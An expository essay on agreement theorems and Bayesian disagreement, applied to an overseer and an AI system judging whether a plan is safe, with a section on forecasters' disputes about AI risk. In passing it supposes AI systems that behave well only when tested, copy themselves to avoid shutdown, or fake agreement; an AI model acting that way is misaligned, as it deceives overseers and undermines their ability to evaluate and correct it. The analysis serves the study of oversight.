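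Hellman proves that if two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they differ by at most ε. If Alice's posterior is *a* in each of her groups, then every weighted average of her posteriors also gives the event probability *a*, including her prior in the closest pair. The same holds for Bob and *b*. Two priors at distance ε differ by at most ε on any event, so *a* and *b* do too. When ε is zero, this is Aumann's theorem.

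Similarly, it cannot be common knowledge that both sides of a bet expect to gain more than ε times half the gap between the highest and lowest payouts. For a ticket that pays between $0 and $22, the limit is 1/22 of $11, or 50 cents, which is exactly what Alice and Bob expected to gain. So there are limits on what can happen even when priors differ.

The limit applies only where chains connect all the states, which makes it less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose two AI systems monitor a network and agree that there is a 1% chance of an alarm tonight. One expects an alarm only if there is an intruder, and the other only if a sensor fails. Their priors differ by only one percentage point. If the alarm goes off and both hear it, they rule out the states without an alarm, and one system is certain that there is an intruder while the other is certain that there isn't. Hellman's theorem still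 holds, but the prior distance among the remaining states is now 1. Small differences about unlikely events therefore matter most after something unlikely has happened, which may be when an overseer most needs advice.

In *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, Bach and Perea give each person a sequence of priors, in which the later ones are used only if something happens that the earlier ones had ruled out. They show that people can have common knowledge of completely opposed posteriors even if their sequences differ only slightly in a single later prior, however far down it is.

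Learning can also bring people closer. The overseer and the system that began with 60% and 10%, and then read the same quiet log, were 50 points apart at the start and are about 25 points apart afterwards. Hellman observes that limits based on present beliefs are often tighter than limits based on the priors people once held. (Whether shared evidence goes on to remove such differences altogether is a separate question.)

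### Where priors come from

Suppose Alice is more optimistic than her sister, and learns that the cause is a gene that either of them could have inherited. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that she cannot reasonably stay more optimistic. Standard models cannot represent her situation, because in them everybody's prior is common knowledge and nobody can assign probabilities to having had a different one.

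Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier viewpoint. From there, Alice has probabilities for events in the world and also for which priors she and other people will receive. He calls these probabilities her *pre-prior*, written q below. Her prior should be what she would get by updating the pre-prior on the news of which priors everyone received. He calls this condition *pre-rationality*. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post about the paper, explains it as treating the details of one's own creation like an update. If Alice receives the prior P and Bob receives P′, then for any event E,

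q(E | Alice has P, Bob has P′) = P(E).

If they had received each other's priors, the condition would give

q(E | Alice has P′, Bob has P) = P′(E).

Suppose Alice thinks that E is equally likely in both cases. The two left-hand sides are then equal, so P(E) = P′(E). If she believes that the swap would have had nothing to do with E, she must therefore have the same prior for E as Bob.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. If one of them attributes the disagreement to different priors, she must believe that her own prior would have favoured a finite universe only where a finite universe was more likely. She must also believe that her colleague's prior has no such connection with the truth, except where it varies along with hers. Genetic inheritance does not support these beliefs, because its rules are the same for siblings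 and do not depend on cosmology. Upbringing does not support them either if children simply copy the adults around them. Some children may be better at extracting information from those adults, but Hanson counts that as a difference in information.

Hanson does not assume that people have the same pre-prior. Two people can satisfy his condition and still have different priors, but only if they also disagree about how those priors arose. This disagreement is the "origin dispute" in his paper's title.

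The dispute depends largely on whether pre-rationality is a reasonable requirement. In the discussion of *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, one participant says that a version of themselves born in the Dark Ages would have held far less rational beliefs and would have been mistaken. Hanson replies that someone who believes "If I'd have been programmed by a crazy person, I'd have crazy beliefs" is indeed not pre-rational. This concedes a lot, because his condition covers every prior that Alice might have received, including ones she would now call crazy. If an experimenter could have made her certain that fleas sing, pre-rationality requires her to believe that fleas probably would sing if the experimenter had done so.

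A weaker condition, which is easier to accept, requires only that Alice's actual prior fit her beliefs about how she got it. If she thinks a genetic lottery made her optimistic, and that the lottery was unrelated to the question, she should not let its result affect her probabilities. This condition rules out keeping an opinion that one attributes to luck, but it does not show that Alice and Bob must agree, because they may have started with different pre-priors.

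Hanson does not discuss AI systems, so applying the argument to them is an inference, and it assumes that they have priors. A developer can keep records of how a system came about, whereas people mostly have to guess at the origins of their temperaments. Suppose a developer trains two systems in the same way, except for the random numbers that set their starting values. Both read the quiet log, and one puts the chance that the server is needed at 3%, the other at 27%. Because the random numbers had nothing to do with the hospital, neither system has any reason to think that it had better starting values, and an overseer who knows how they were trained should treat the difference between their estimates as noise.

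Other differences in training should be treated differently. If one system learned from more maintenance records, the two differ in information, which the agreement theorem covers. If the developer tried many versions and kept the one that best predicted past outages, that selection makes the system's beliefs more likely to be true, at least on similar questions. If the developer instead rewarded answers that customers found reassuring, the system would have become confident whether or not its plans were safe, so its confidence gives the overseer no evidence that they are.

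The overseer faces the same questions. The 60% may come partly from years of seeing old servers turn out to matter and partly from an anxious disposition. Only the experience deserves weight, and the overseer has no training log to help separate the two.

### Which prior?

Hanson's argument can show at most that two agents should have the same prior, not whether that prior should be 10%, 60% or something else. Harsanyi thought that rationality could also determine which prior they should have, and proposed criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish.

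The prior we get from indifference depends on how we list the possibilities. If the server is either needed or not needed, the prior probability that it is needed is 1/2. If it is needed every day, needed only at the end of the year, or not needed, the probability is 2/3. We still assume that a needed server has a 1/4 chance of being as quiet as this one. After reading the log, someone who started from 1/2 should be at 20%, and someone who started from 2/3 should be at 33%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which list to use.

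Hédoin also objects that even an agreed set of criteria for choosing priors could mislead when events depend on what people do. Suppose Alice wanted to use such criteria to predict Bob. What Bob does depends on what he believes, so the criteria will guide her correctly only if he uses them too. If she doubts that he does, she should predict him in some other way. An AI system estimating whether an overseer will approve its plan would face the same difficulty.

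People often start from similar assumptions. The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Hédoin quotes, attributes common priors to a common culture, which plausibly explains why two engineers from the same hospital might have nearly the same prior about an old server. On that account, whether an AI system shares their prior depends on what the system learned and how its developer trained it. An overseer cannot assume that it does just because the system reasons well, which is one reason to look for agreement protocols that work without a common prior.

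## Shared evidence and argument when priors differ

The overseer and the AI system that began at 60% and 10% were still about 25 percentage points apart after both had read the same quiet log. More evidence should bring them closer, provided they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then multiplies both their odds by the same factor. The overseer started at odds of 3 to 2 and the system at 1 to 9, so the overseer's odds were 13.5 times the system's, and that ratio stays the same whatever they learn. The gap in percentage points can still shrink as both approach certainty. Three pieces of evidence as strong as the quiet log would take them from 60% and 10% to about 2.3% and 0.2%.

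### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. They considered people who have different priors but see the same evidence, whereas Aumann's two people share a prior and have different evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same endless sequence of observations and agree on which events have positive probability. Then both are certain from the start that their probabilities for everything still to come will eventually become arbitrarily close.

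QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves this by tracking the ratio between the probability that Alice gave to the observations so far and the probability that Bob gave them. If Alice gives the next observation probability q and Bob gives it p, then seeing it multiplies the ratio by q/p. Under Bob's probabilities, the average of q/p is 1, because weighting each q/p by p and adding the results gives the sum of Alice's probabilities, which is 1. Bob therefore expects the ratio to stay the same on average. A ratio with this property that can never be negative must converge to a finite limit, and the condition on Alice's and Bob's priors ensures that the limit is not zero. Once the ratio has settled, q/p must be close to 1, so Alice and Bob make nearly the same predictions.

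*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition as agreement about which events are possible. This is demanding because these include events that would take forever to observe. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and Bob is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Both give a positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses. But each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads that the other expects, so no number of tosses will change either's mind.

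The theorem also does not establish how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulates two people who are unsure of a coin's bias: a sceptic who initially expects 11% heads and an optimist who expects 89%. The distance between them is the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event. In 80 simulated sequences, with biases drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, the average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. By then their probabilities for the next toss differed by only about a third of a percentage point, so they can seem to agree while remaining 30 points apart on some question about the long run.

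Agreement need not grow steadily. In another of QuantEcon's examples, the distance between two people's beliefs starts at 0.20, and both expect the first observation to increase it, one to 0.23 and the other to 0.30. The second observation then reduces it to zero.

### A safety test that drives people apart

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predicting observations, but an overseer usually wants to know something that the observations bear on only indirectly, such as whether an AI system is safe.

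Suppose Alice and Bob are both overseers and both start with a probability of 0.5 that a system is safe. The system then takes a safety test and passes. They agree that a safe system passes with probability 0.9. Alice thinks an unsafe one passes with probability 0.3, so her new probability is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Bob thinks that unsafe systems recognise tests and behave well during them, and so pass with probability 0.95. The same calculation gives him a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.95), or about 0.49, that the system is safe.

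| | Unsafe system passes | Safe, after a pass | Safe, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Bob | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

A failure would have separated them even more. Bob would have found it mildly reassuring, because he thinks a system that is hiding something is less likely to fail than an honest one.

Repeating the test widens the disagreement at first. If the results are independent, ten passes in a row raise Alice's probability that the system is safe above 99.99% and lower Bob's to 37%. If the system's long-run pass rate is 90%, Bob gradually concludes from the failures that it is safe, although he needs roughly 140 tests to reach 95% confidence. If the long-run pass rate is 95%, Bob becomes certain that the system is unsafe, while Alice becomes certain that it is safe, because 95% is much closer to the 90% she expects of a safe system than to the 30%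 she expects of an unsafe one. The theorem does not guarantee agreement in this case because Alice gave no probability to a long-run pass rate of 95%.

Two people with different priors can see the same evidence and still disagree without either misapplying Bayes' rule. John Bullock makes this point about voters, arguing that learning need not create agreement among Bayesians, so disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

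### Small doubts about the evidence

Alice's view is still odd, because even after 9,500 passes in 10,000 tests she would think that the system passes 90% of the time and has been lucky. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, object to this feature of standard models of learning. In their example, inspectors look for nuclear residue. Residue at three sites would seem to prove that a country had a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest that something was wrong with the measurements.

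Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people do not rule out any possible long-run frequency of each result. Blackwell and Dubins's condition then holds, and people come to agree about how often each will occur. They may still disagree about what the results mean, because a safe system and an unsafe one could produce the same frequency.

A little doubt about a test can cause a lot of disagreement, as we can see by putting numbers into one of their examples. Alice is 99% sure that the test's accuracy is within half a percentage point of 90%, and Bob is 99% sure that it is within half a point of 92%. Each allows a 1% chance that the test is uninformative, in which case any pass rate is as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Alice starts with a probability of 1/3 that the system is safe, and Bob with 2/3.

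Over a very long series of tests, the system passes 90% of the time. Alice expected that rate from a safe system, so her probability rises above 99.9%. Bob expected 92% from a safe system and 8% from an unsafe one. Since the rate matches neither, he concludes that the test is uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the pass rate had been 92%, Bob would have become nearly certain and Alice would have stayed at 1/3. If it had been 50%, neither would have moved. Whatever the rate, their probabilities end up about a third apart or more. This remains true if we shrink the 1% doubt and bring the two expected rates closer together, as long as their narrow ranges do not overlap. Before the tests start, each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other person won't.

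Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in every standard model, some vanishingly small doubt about the signals is enough to produce lasting disagreement. But in their main example, agreement survives if people's doubts fall off as quickly as the tails of a normal distribution, though not if they have the thicker tails of a log-normal one.

The result works better as an objection to the theory of common priors than as a prediction about overseers. It depends on Bob treating 90% as decisively different from 92%, and telling those rates apart takes about a thousand tests. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubts are small, beliefs can be very close for long periods before such fine distinctions matter. A dispute about whether unsafe systems recognise tests is more troublesome in practice, because it can divide people after a single result.

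### Exchanging opinions in the laboratory

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested how well people learn from each other's opinions when everyone's evidence comes from the same known source. Participants received private information, acted on it, and then saw a public statistic summarising everyone's actions. They could then update and act again. Perfect Bayesians would repeat this until they had pooled all their information. The theory roughly predicted what participants did, but they learned less from the public statistic than they could have and pooled only part of their information.

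In the experiments reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), participants kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree and it was common knowledge that they disagreed. A likely reason is that they discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, although they made good use of the same kind of information when the experimenters showed it to them directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of others' ability to make decisions.

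Errors can spread through such an exchange, so some scepticism is sensible. In *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation*, Linardi (2017) added random noise to the conversation that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe, in which two people take turns stating their posteriors. The resulting public estimate was sometimes no closer than the common prior to what the two would believe if they pooled their evidence.

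### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

Disputes about the future of AI are harder than those in a laboratory, where the experimenter can at least tell everyone where the evidence comes from. The Forecasting Research Institute studied such disputes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants worked in stages, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

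Few participants changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert ended with a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The two groups were often much closer on short-term questions. For example, the experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

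AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then occurred. This is the kind of shared evidence that ought to help, and it favours those who expected faster progress. But the Institute's next study suggests that it may do little to settle the argument about extinction.

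In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

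The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI at the time. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so the gap is unlikely to be due simply to misunderstanding the arguments.

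Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents who were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 points. Economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes, so the surprises of 2025 need not have brought the two sides together.

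It would be unfair to call the sceptics stubborn for expecting their probabilities to change so little. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%.

The two sides also read the cruxes differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if participants learned only that an AI system had resisted shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine something harmless that met the wording of the question. This resembles Alice and Bob's quarrel over the safety test. Broader differences lay behind these readings. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group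 thought of the many species that had died out after humans arrived.

The groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population. Much of their dispute was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

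The study, also published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), involved only 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it cannot show how often argument brings people's views closer together. Scientists who have worked with their opponents on joint experiments report more mixed results. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

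Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed more mildly when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them in November 2026. In Patel's summary (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research enough to speed it up enormously without more computing hardware. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident that they could.

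If Kokotajlo's probability were exactly 50%, his odds would be four times Erdil's. Evidence that both considered four times as likely if the explosion was coming as if it was not would raise Erdil's probability to 50% and Kokotajlo's to 80%. By comparison, the median concerned participant's initial odds in the 2023 study were over 300 times the median sceptic's. Kokotajlo and Erdil did not regard their difference as large, and without agreeing on a probability, they agreed that either one was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

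### Are such disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are disagreements honest?*, take a harsher view of disagreements that survive discussion. They start from the agreement theorem and note that real people knowingly disagree all the time. They think random influences on belief and priors that favour each person's own reasoning over other people's could explain most of this disagreement. But when people criticise others, they seem to apply standards of rationality that rule out favouring oneself in this way. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break the standards they apply to others, which they can do while sincerely believing everything they say.

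Some disagreements fit this description, but persistence alone cannot show that a particular one does, because differing priors are enough to explain it. Even if Bob doesn't think he reasons better than Alice, their views can move further apart after every test while both follow Bayes' rule, simply because they have different opinions about how unsafe systems behave.

Differing trust is also enough to sustain disagreement. The participants in Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment made poor use of what others knew because they doubted that others had acted sensibly on it. If that doubt was excessive, their mistake somewhat resembles the self-favouring priors that Cowen and Hanson describe. It was a double standard only if they would have condemned the same doubt in someone else. The forecasters' distrust was partly different, since it concerned how far anyone should rely on theoretical arguments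 with many steps.

Cowen and Hanson could ask why Bob should favour his own view of unsafe systems over Alice's, when he might easily have had hers. This question leads back to the dispute over where priors come from. Bob may have an answer, for example that he has watched systems behave differently under test. If his only reason is that the view is his, their criticism has some force.

### Agreeing on evidence without agreeing on priors

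Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks that people will never agree on subtle questions of priors and that science is useful partly because they don't have to. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court. A court excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are good Bayesian evidence, and scientists also restrict the kinds of evidence and argument that count. What remains can be strong enough to overwhelm differences in priors. In the 2023 study, the sceptics initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned participants put it at 25%. Evidence that both groups considered 9,000 times likelier if a catastrophe was coming than if one was not would raise those probabilities to 90% and 99.97%.

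Such evidence works only if people agree on how to read it, and scientific procedure can help with that too. Alice and Bob disagree about whether unsafe systems recognise tests, so they could ask researchers to build 100 systems known to be unsafe and count how many pass. They could agree in advance to accept the result. If 30 passed, Bob should move to Alice's 75%. If 93 passed, Alice should move to Bob's 49%. Bob might still object that systems made unsafe on purpose differ from those that become unsafe by accident, in which case they would need another experiment.

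The drawback is that science is slow. Cotra points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before a scientific consensus emerged. She fears the same caution could be fatal with AI, which changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because developers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

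Cotra nevertheless thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time on enough to justify serious technical standards. Researchers no longer have to guess whether people will build AI agents or let them run unsupervised, and they have thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards.

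## Agreement by agents with limited messages and computation

Nothing so far guarantees that exchanging estimates is quicker than settling a question by experiment, though it ought to be. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the exchange must end, but their proof allows it to take nearly as many statements as there are states. If thirty yes-or-no facts about a hospital's computers bear on whether a plan is safe, there are about a billion states. An overseer and an AI system exchanging one estimate per second might then need 34 years.

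Calculation is also a problem because an exact Bayesian needs a probability for every state and must update on every message. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), mentions a world described by 10,000 yes-or-no facts, where the number of states has over 3,000 digits. He began his research expecting that honest, rational people disagree because agreement takes too many messages and too much computation. He found that the number of messages is much less of an obstacle than he had thought, but his answer about computation is harder to interpret.

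### How many messages agreement takes

Two people have reached *(ε, δ)-agreement* about a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a plan is safe, when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proves that if they share a prior and take turns stating their current estimates, they reach this agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible states of the world. If they want to be within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages.

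The proof relies on a surprising fact, which Aaronson credits to Hanson, that a speaker should expect the listener's next estimate to equal her own on average. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice, after hearing this, replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than, say, 15%. Her figure already allows for what he said, and she cannot predict in which direction the rest of his evidence will move him.

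Let A be the estimate that Alice has just stated, and B Bob's estimate after hearing it. Among all the states in which she would have stated the same number, the average of B is A. The average of A × B over all states is therefore the same as the average of A², which gives

average of (B − A)² = average of B² − average of A².

If A and B still differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, the left-hand side is greater than δε². So every message that leaves a disagreement this large raises the average square of the estimates by at least δε². The average square of estimates between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

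In the opening hospital example, which has four equally likely states, the average square rises. The system reads the logs and speaks first.

| Whose estimate | Possible values | Average square |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's, before looking | 3/4 | 0.5625 |
| The system's, after reading the logs | 1 or 1/2, equally likely | 0.625 |
| The overseer's, after testing the backup and hearing the system | 1 (probability 3/4) or 0 (probability 1/4) | 0.75 |

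The last step adds 0.125 to the average square. The overseer agrees with the system whenever the system reports 1 and ends up 1/2 away whenever the system reports 1/2, so the average squared difference is half of 1/4, which is also 0.125. The average square cannot rise further after that, because everyone who hears the overseer is certain.

If the prior probability is p, the average square starts at p² or more and never exceeds p. The total rise is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. This improvement, which Aaronson mentions in his lecture on common knowledge, reduces the 1,000 messages to 250.

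An exact probability can have endless digits, so even a few messages can involve a lot of communication. Aaronson therefore gives a version with two-bit messages. Alice and Bob imagine a third person, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears everything they say but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob each say only whether their estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to make small, is 3,072. That would mean about three million messages in our example. He also shows that if N people pass estimates along a network in which nobody is more than d steps from anybody else, the number of messages grows in proportion to Nd²/(δε²).

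Some conversations take almost 1/ε² messages. Aaronson constructs one in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of plus and minus signs, and the quantity they are estimating depends on products of signs from the two lists. Alice's first estimate reveals her first sign. Bob multiplies it by his first sign, which she does not know, and this moves his estimate 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals his sign, so she can work out a new product that he does not know, and they continue this way down the lists.

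Alice and Bob could reach agreement in two messages by telling each other less. Each sends a short list of signs but replaces some with random ones, more often towards the end, so that the signs gradually become less informative. If δ is 0.1, about 24 signs from each are enough, however small ε is. They then agree without sharing most of their evidence, which is one reason to check separately whether an agreed estimate is accurate.

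*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding the shortest conversation can be intractable when the conversation has to lead to a perfect decision. A version of the argument uses radio stations. Alice and Bob each receive the name of a station. They have either the same station or two that would interfere with each other, and a third person must decide which. If no two interfering stations share a frequency, Alice can send her station's frequency and Bob can say whether his is the same. Using fewer frequencies makes her message shorter. Conversely, any short conversation that always works provides a way to assign the stations only a few frequencies, and finding such an assignment is a notoriously hard problem. Unless P = NP, a fast algorithm for perfect decisions must sometimes produce conversations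 exponentially longer than the shortest. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for decisions that are only nearly as good, and the length of its conversations does not depend on how many observations are possible.

### What the bound does not guarantee

The probability 1 − δ is measured under the common prior. Aaronson's result therefore means that both people enter the conversation expecting to agree, which he contrasts with real arguments, where opponents seldom expect to persuade or be persuaded. If their shared prior assigns a tiny probability to the actual state, they may disagree for much longer. Aaronson conjectures that for some questions, any protocol that guarantees agreement in every state would need a number of bits proportional to the length of their evidence.

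The agreement may also be temporary. Aaronson's proof shows that Alice and Bob must nearly agree at some point, but new information can move them apart again. Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement *lasting* if continuing the exchange could never change it. In their version, the two state which action they think is best, and lasting agreement can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. Alice and Bob could instead describe what they had seen, which would take each of them only 30 bits if there were a billion possible observations.

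Perfect reasoners could produce almost any single sequence of opinions, but they should not be able to predict each other's disagreement. If an overseer states an estimate and can reliably tell that the system will respond with a higher one, at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. Most human arguments fail this test, since people can usually predict which side their opponent will be on after the next exchange.

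### Imitating Bayesians by sampling

An agent that cannot list all the states may still be able to draw some at random. Aaronson assumes that Alice and Bob can each work out the quantity they are discussing from a complete description of a state. He also assumes that each can draw random states that fit any evidence Alice might have, or any evidence Bob might have. An AI system that had read the logs would need to draw situations that fit them, work out what the overseer would have seen in each, and then draw situations that fit what the overseer would have seen. Aaronson does not assume that Alice and Bob can draw states that also fit what they have said to each other.

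Sampling gives only approximate estimates, and a tiny error can matter a lot. Suppose Alice should say "high" if the value she is estimating is above 0.6 and "medium" otherwise, and the exact value is 0.6000001. She would need an enormous number of samples to tell which word is correct, yet Bob might draw quite different conclusions from the two words.

In Aaronson's solution, both of them add noise. Alice rounds her estimate and adds a random amount, at most about ε/40 in either direction, with small amounts more likely than large ones. Changing her estimate from 0.6000001 to 0.5999999 then barely changes what Bob is likely to hear. Perfect Bayesians who added this kind of noise would still reach (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 2/(δε²) messages, or 2,000 in our example.

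Before the conversation starts, Alice builds a tree of imagined states. She draws K states that fit her evidence. For each of these, she draws K states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true state. For each of Bob's states, she draws K that she would consider possible, and so on, with one level for every message. Her opening estimate is the average over the first level. When Bob replies, she uses the lower levels to work out what he would probably have said in each imagined state, and gives more weight to the states where his actual message was likely.

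The size of the tree does not depend on the number of states, because the accuracy of an average depends on the size of the sample rather than the size of the population. An opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country for the same reason.

The tree is enormous all the same. It has about K^R entries for R messages, and K must itself be huge, because Alice needs to find states that explain everything Bob has said. If a message had a one-in-a-million chance from her point of view, she would need about a million samples to find a single state that could have produced it. Aaronson's total is of the order of

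exp( 8 ln(550/ε) / (δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ) / (δε²) )

steps, each of which involves drawing a state and evaluating it. Here ζ measures how easily an observer could detect the imitation. If ε and δ are both 1/2, so that Alice and Bob want only an even chance of being within 50 percentage points, Aaronson puts the number of samples above 2^36,864, which has over 11,000 digits. That is far more than the number of states in a world described by 10,000 facts, so an agent that could go through those states one by one would finish sooner. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the formula gives a number with about 30 billion digits. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), which obtains similar message bounds without a prior, describes the cost as super-exponential in 1/ε.

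Aaronson replies that the first efficient algorithm for a problem is often impractical and that later ones improve on it. He asks whether the number of samples could fall to c^(1/(δε²)) for some constant c. But even with c = 2, that would be 2^1,000 samples in our example. It is more promising to question the assumption that agents cannot sample states that fit the conversation so far. Someone who hears a colleague call a plan risky thinks straight away of reasons for calling it risky, without imagining millions of hospitals and discarding those in which the colleague would have said something else. Aaronson expects real agents to have some such ability. If so, his figure greatly overstates the computation they need, but he does not calculate how much they would need. Nayebi, who also drops the common prior, still finds exponential slowdowns for limited agents with noisy messages.

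Agreement between limited agents also needs a definition that excludes cheating. Alice and Bob could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3, though they would never agree if one of them had just as arbitrarily said 2/3. Aaronson therefore requires a good-faith effort to reason as a Bayesian would, and proposes testing it with a referee who has unlimited computing power. The referee sees the true state and a transcript of the conversation, and tries to tell whether the speakers were perfect Bayesians or imitators. The imitation succeeds if the referee can do little better than guess, and ζ is the largest advantage the referee may have.

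This test is demanding, and Aaronson offers it as a sufficient but perhaps not necessary condition for honest agreement. Agreement between agents that pass it is worth as much as agreement between Bayesians would have been, and has the same limitations. An overseer could not normally apply the test, because it requires knowing what perfect Bayesians would have said. If two AI systems arrive at the same number, the overseer therefore can't normally tell whether they imitated Bayesians very well or both gave an arbitrary answer such as 1/3.

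Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the theory departs from reality in assuming common priors. His message bound supports the first conclusion well, but his sampling result supports it only in principle, because an agent would need 2^36,864 samples, which is too many to compute in practice. He suggests that people's priors are part of what makes them who they are, though he does not think every prior is rational.

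### Disagreement between Bayesian wannabes

Hanson (2003) argues in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* that if limited agents keep disagreeing, their disagreement cannot fundamentally be about their evidence. A *Bayesian wannabe* is an agent who would be a Bayesian but for limits on computation. Its estimate is what a perfect Bayesian would estimate from the same evidence, plus an error that can vary with the evidence in any way.

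Bayesian wannabes can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, which contains an earlier version of the argument, describes two people valuing a gold coin. They agree on its height, its radius and the price of gold, but use different approximations of π. If one uses 3.14 and the other 22/7, their valuations differ by about 0.1%.

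Hanson's theorem finds a disagreement of this kind behind every persistent disagreement between wannabes who share a prior and meet some modest conditions. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the disagreement is common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that an AI system gives a plan a 95% probability of being safe and its overseer gives it 70%. As in the proof of Aumann's theorem, let R be the set of states that a chain can reach from the true one. Perfect Bayesians with the same evidence as the system would average P(safe | R) over those states, and so would perfect Bayesians with the overseer's evidence. The average errors are therefore

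- for the system, 0.95 − P(safe | R);
- for the overseer, 0.70 − P(safe | R).

These differ by 25 percentage points whatever P(safe | R) is, so at least one party is biased.

Each party presumably thinks that its own average error in such situations is zero, since it could correct any bias it knew about. The system must then believe that the overseer's average error is −25 points, while the overseer believes that its own average error is zero. They therefore disagree about the overseer's average error by as much as they disagree about the plan.

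The average error is the same in every state, so the logs and the backup test don't affect it. Anyone with enough computing power could calculate it from the prior and a description of how the two parties make their estimates. Hanson therefore compares this disagreement to the one about π.

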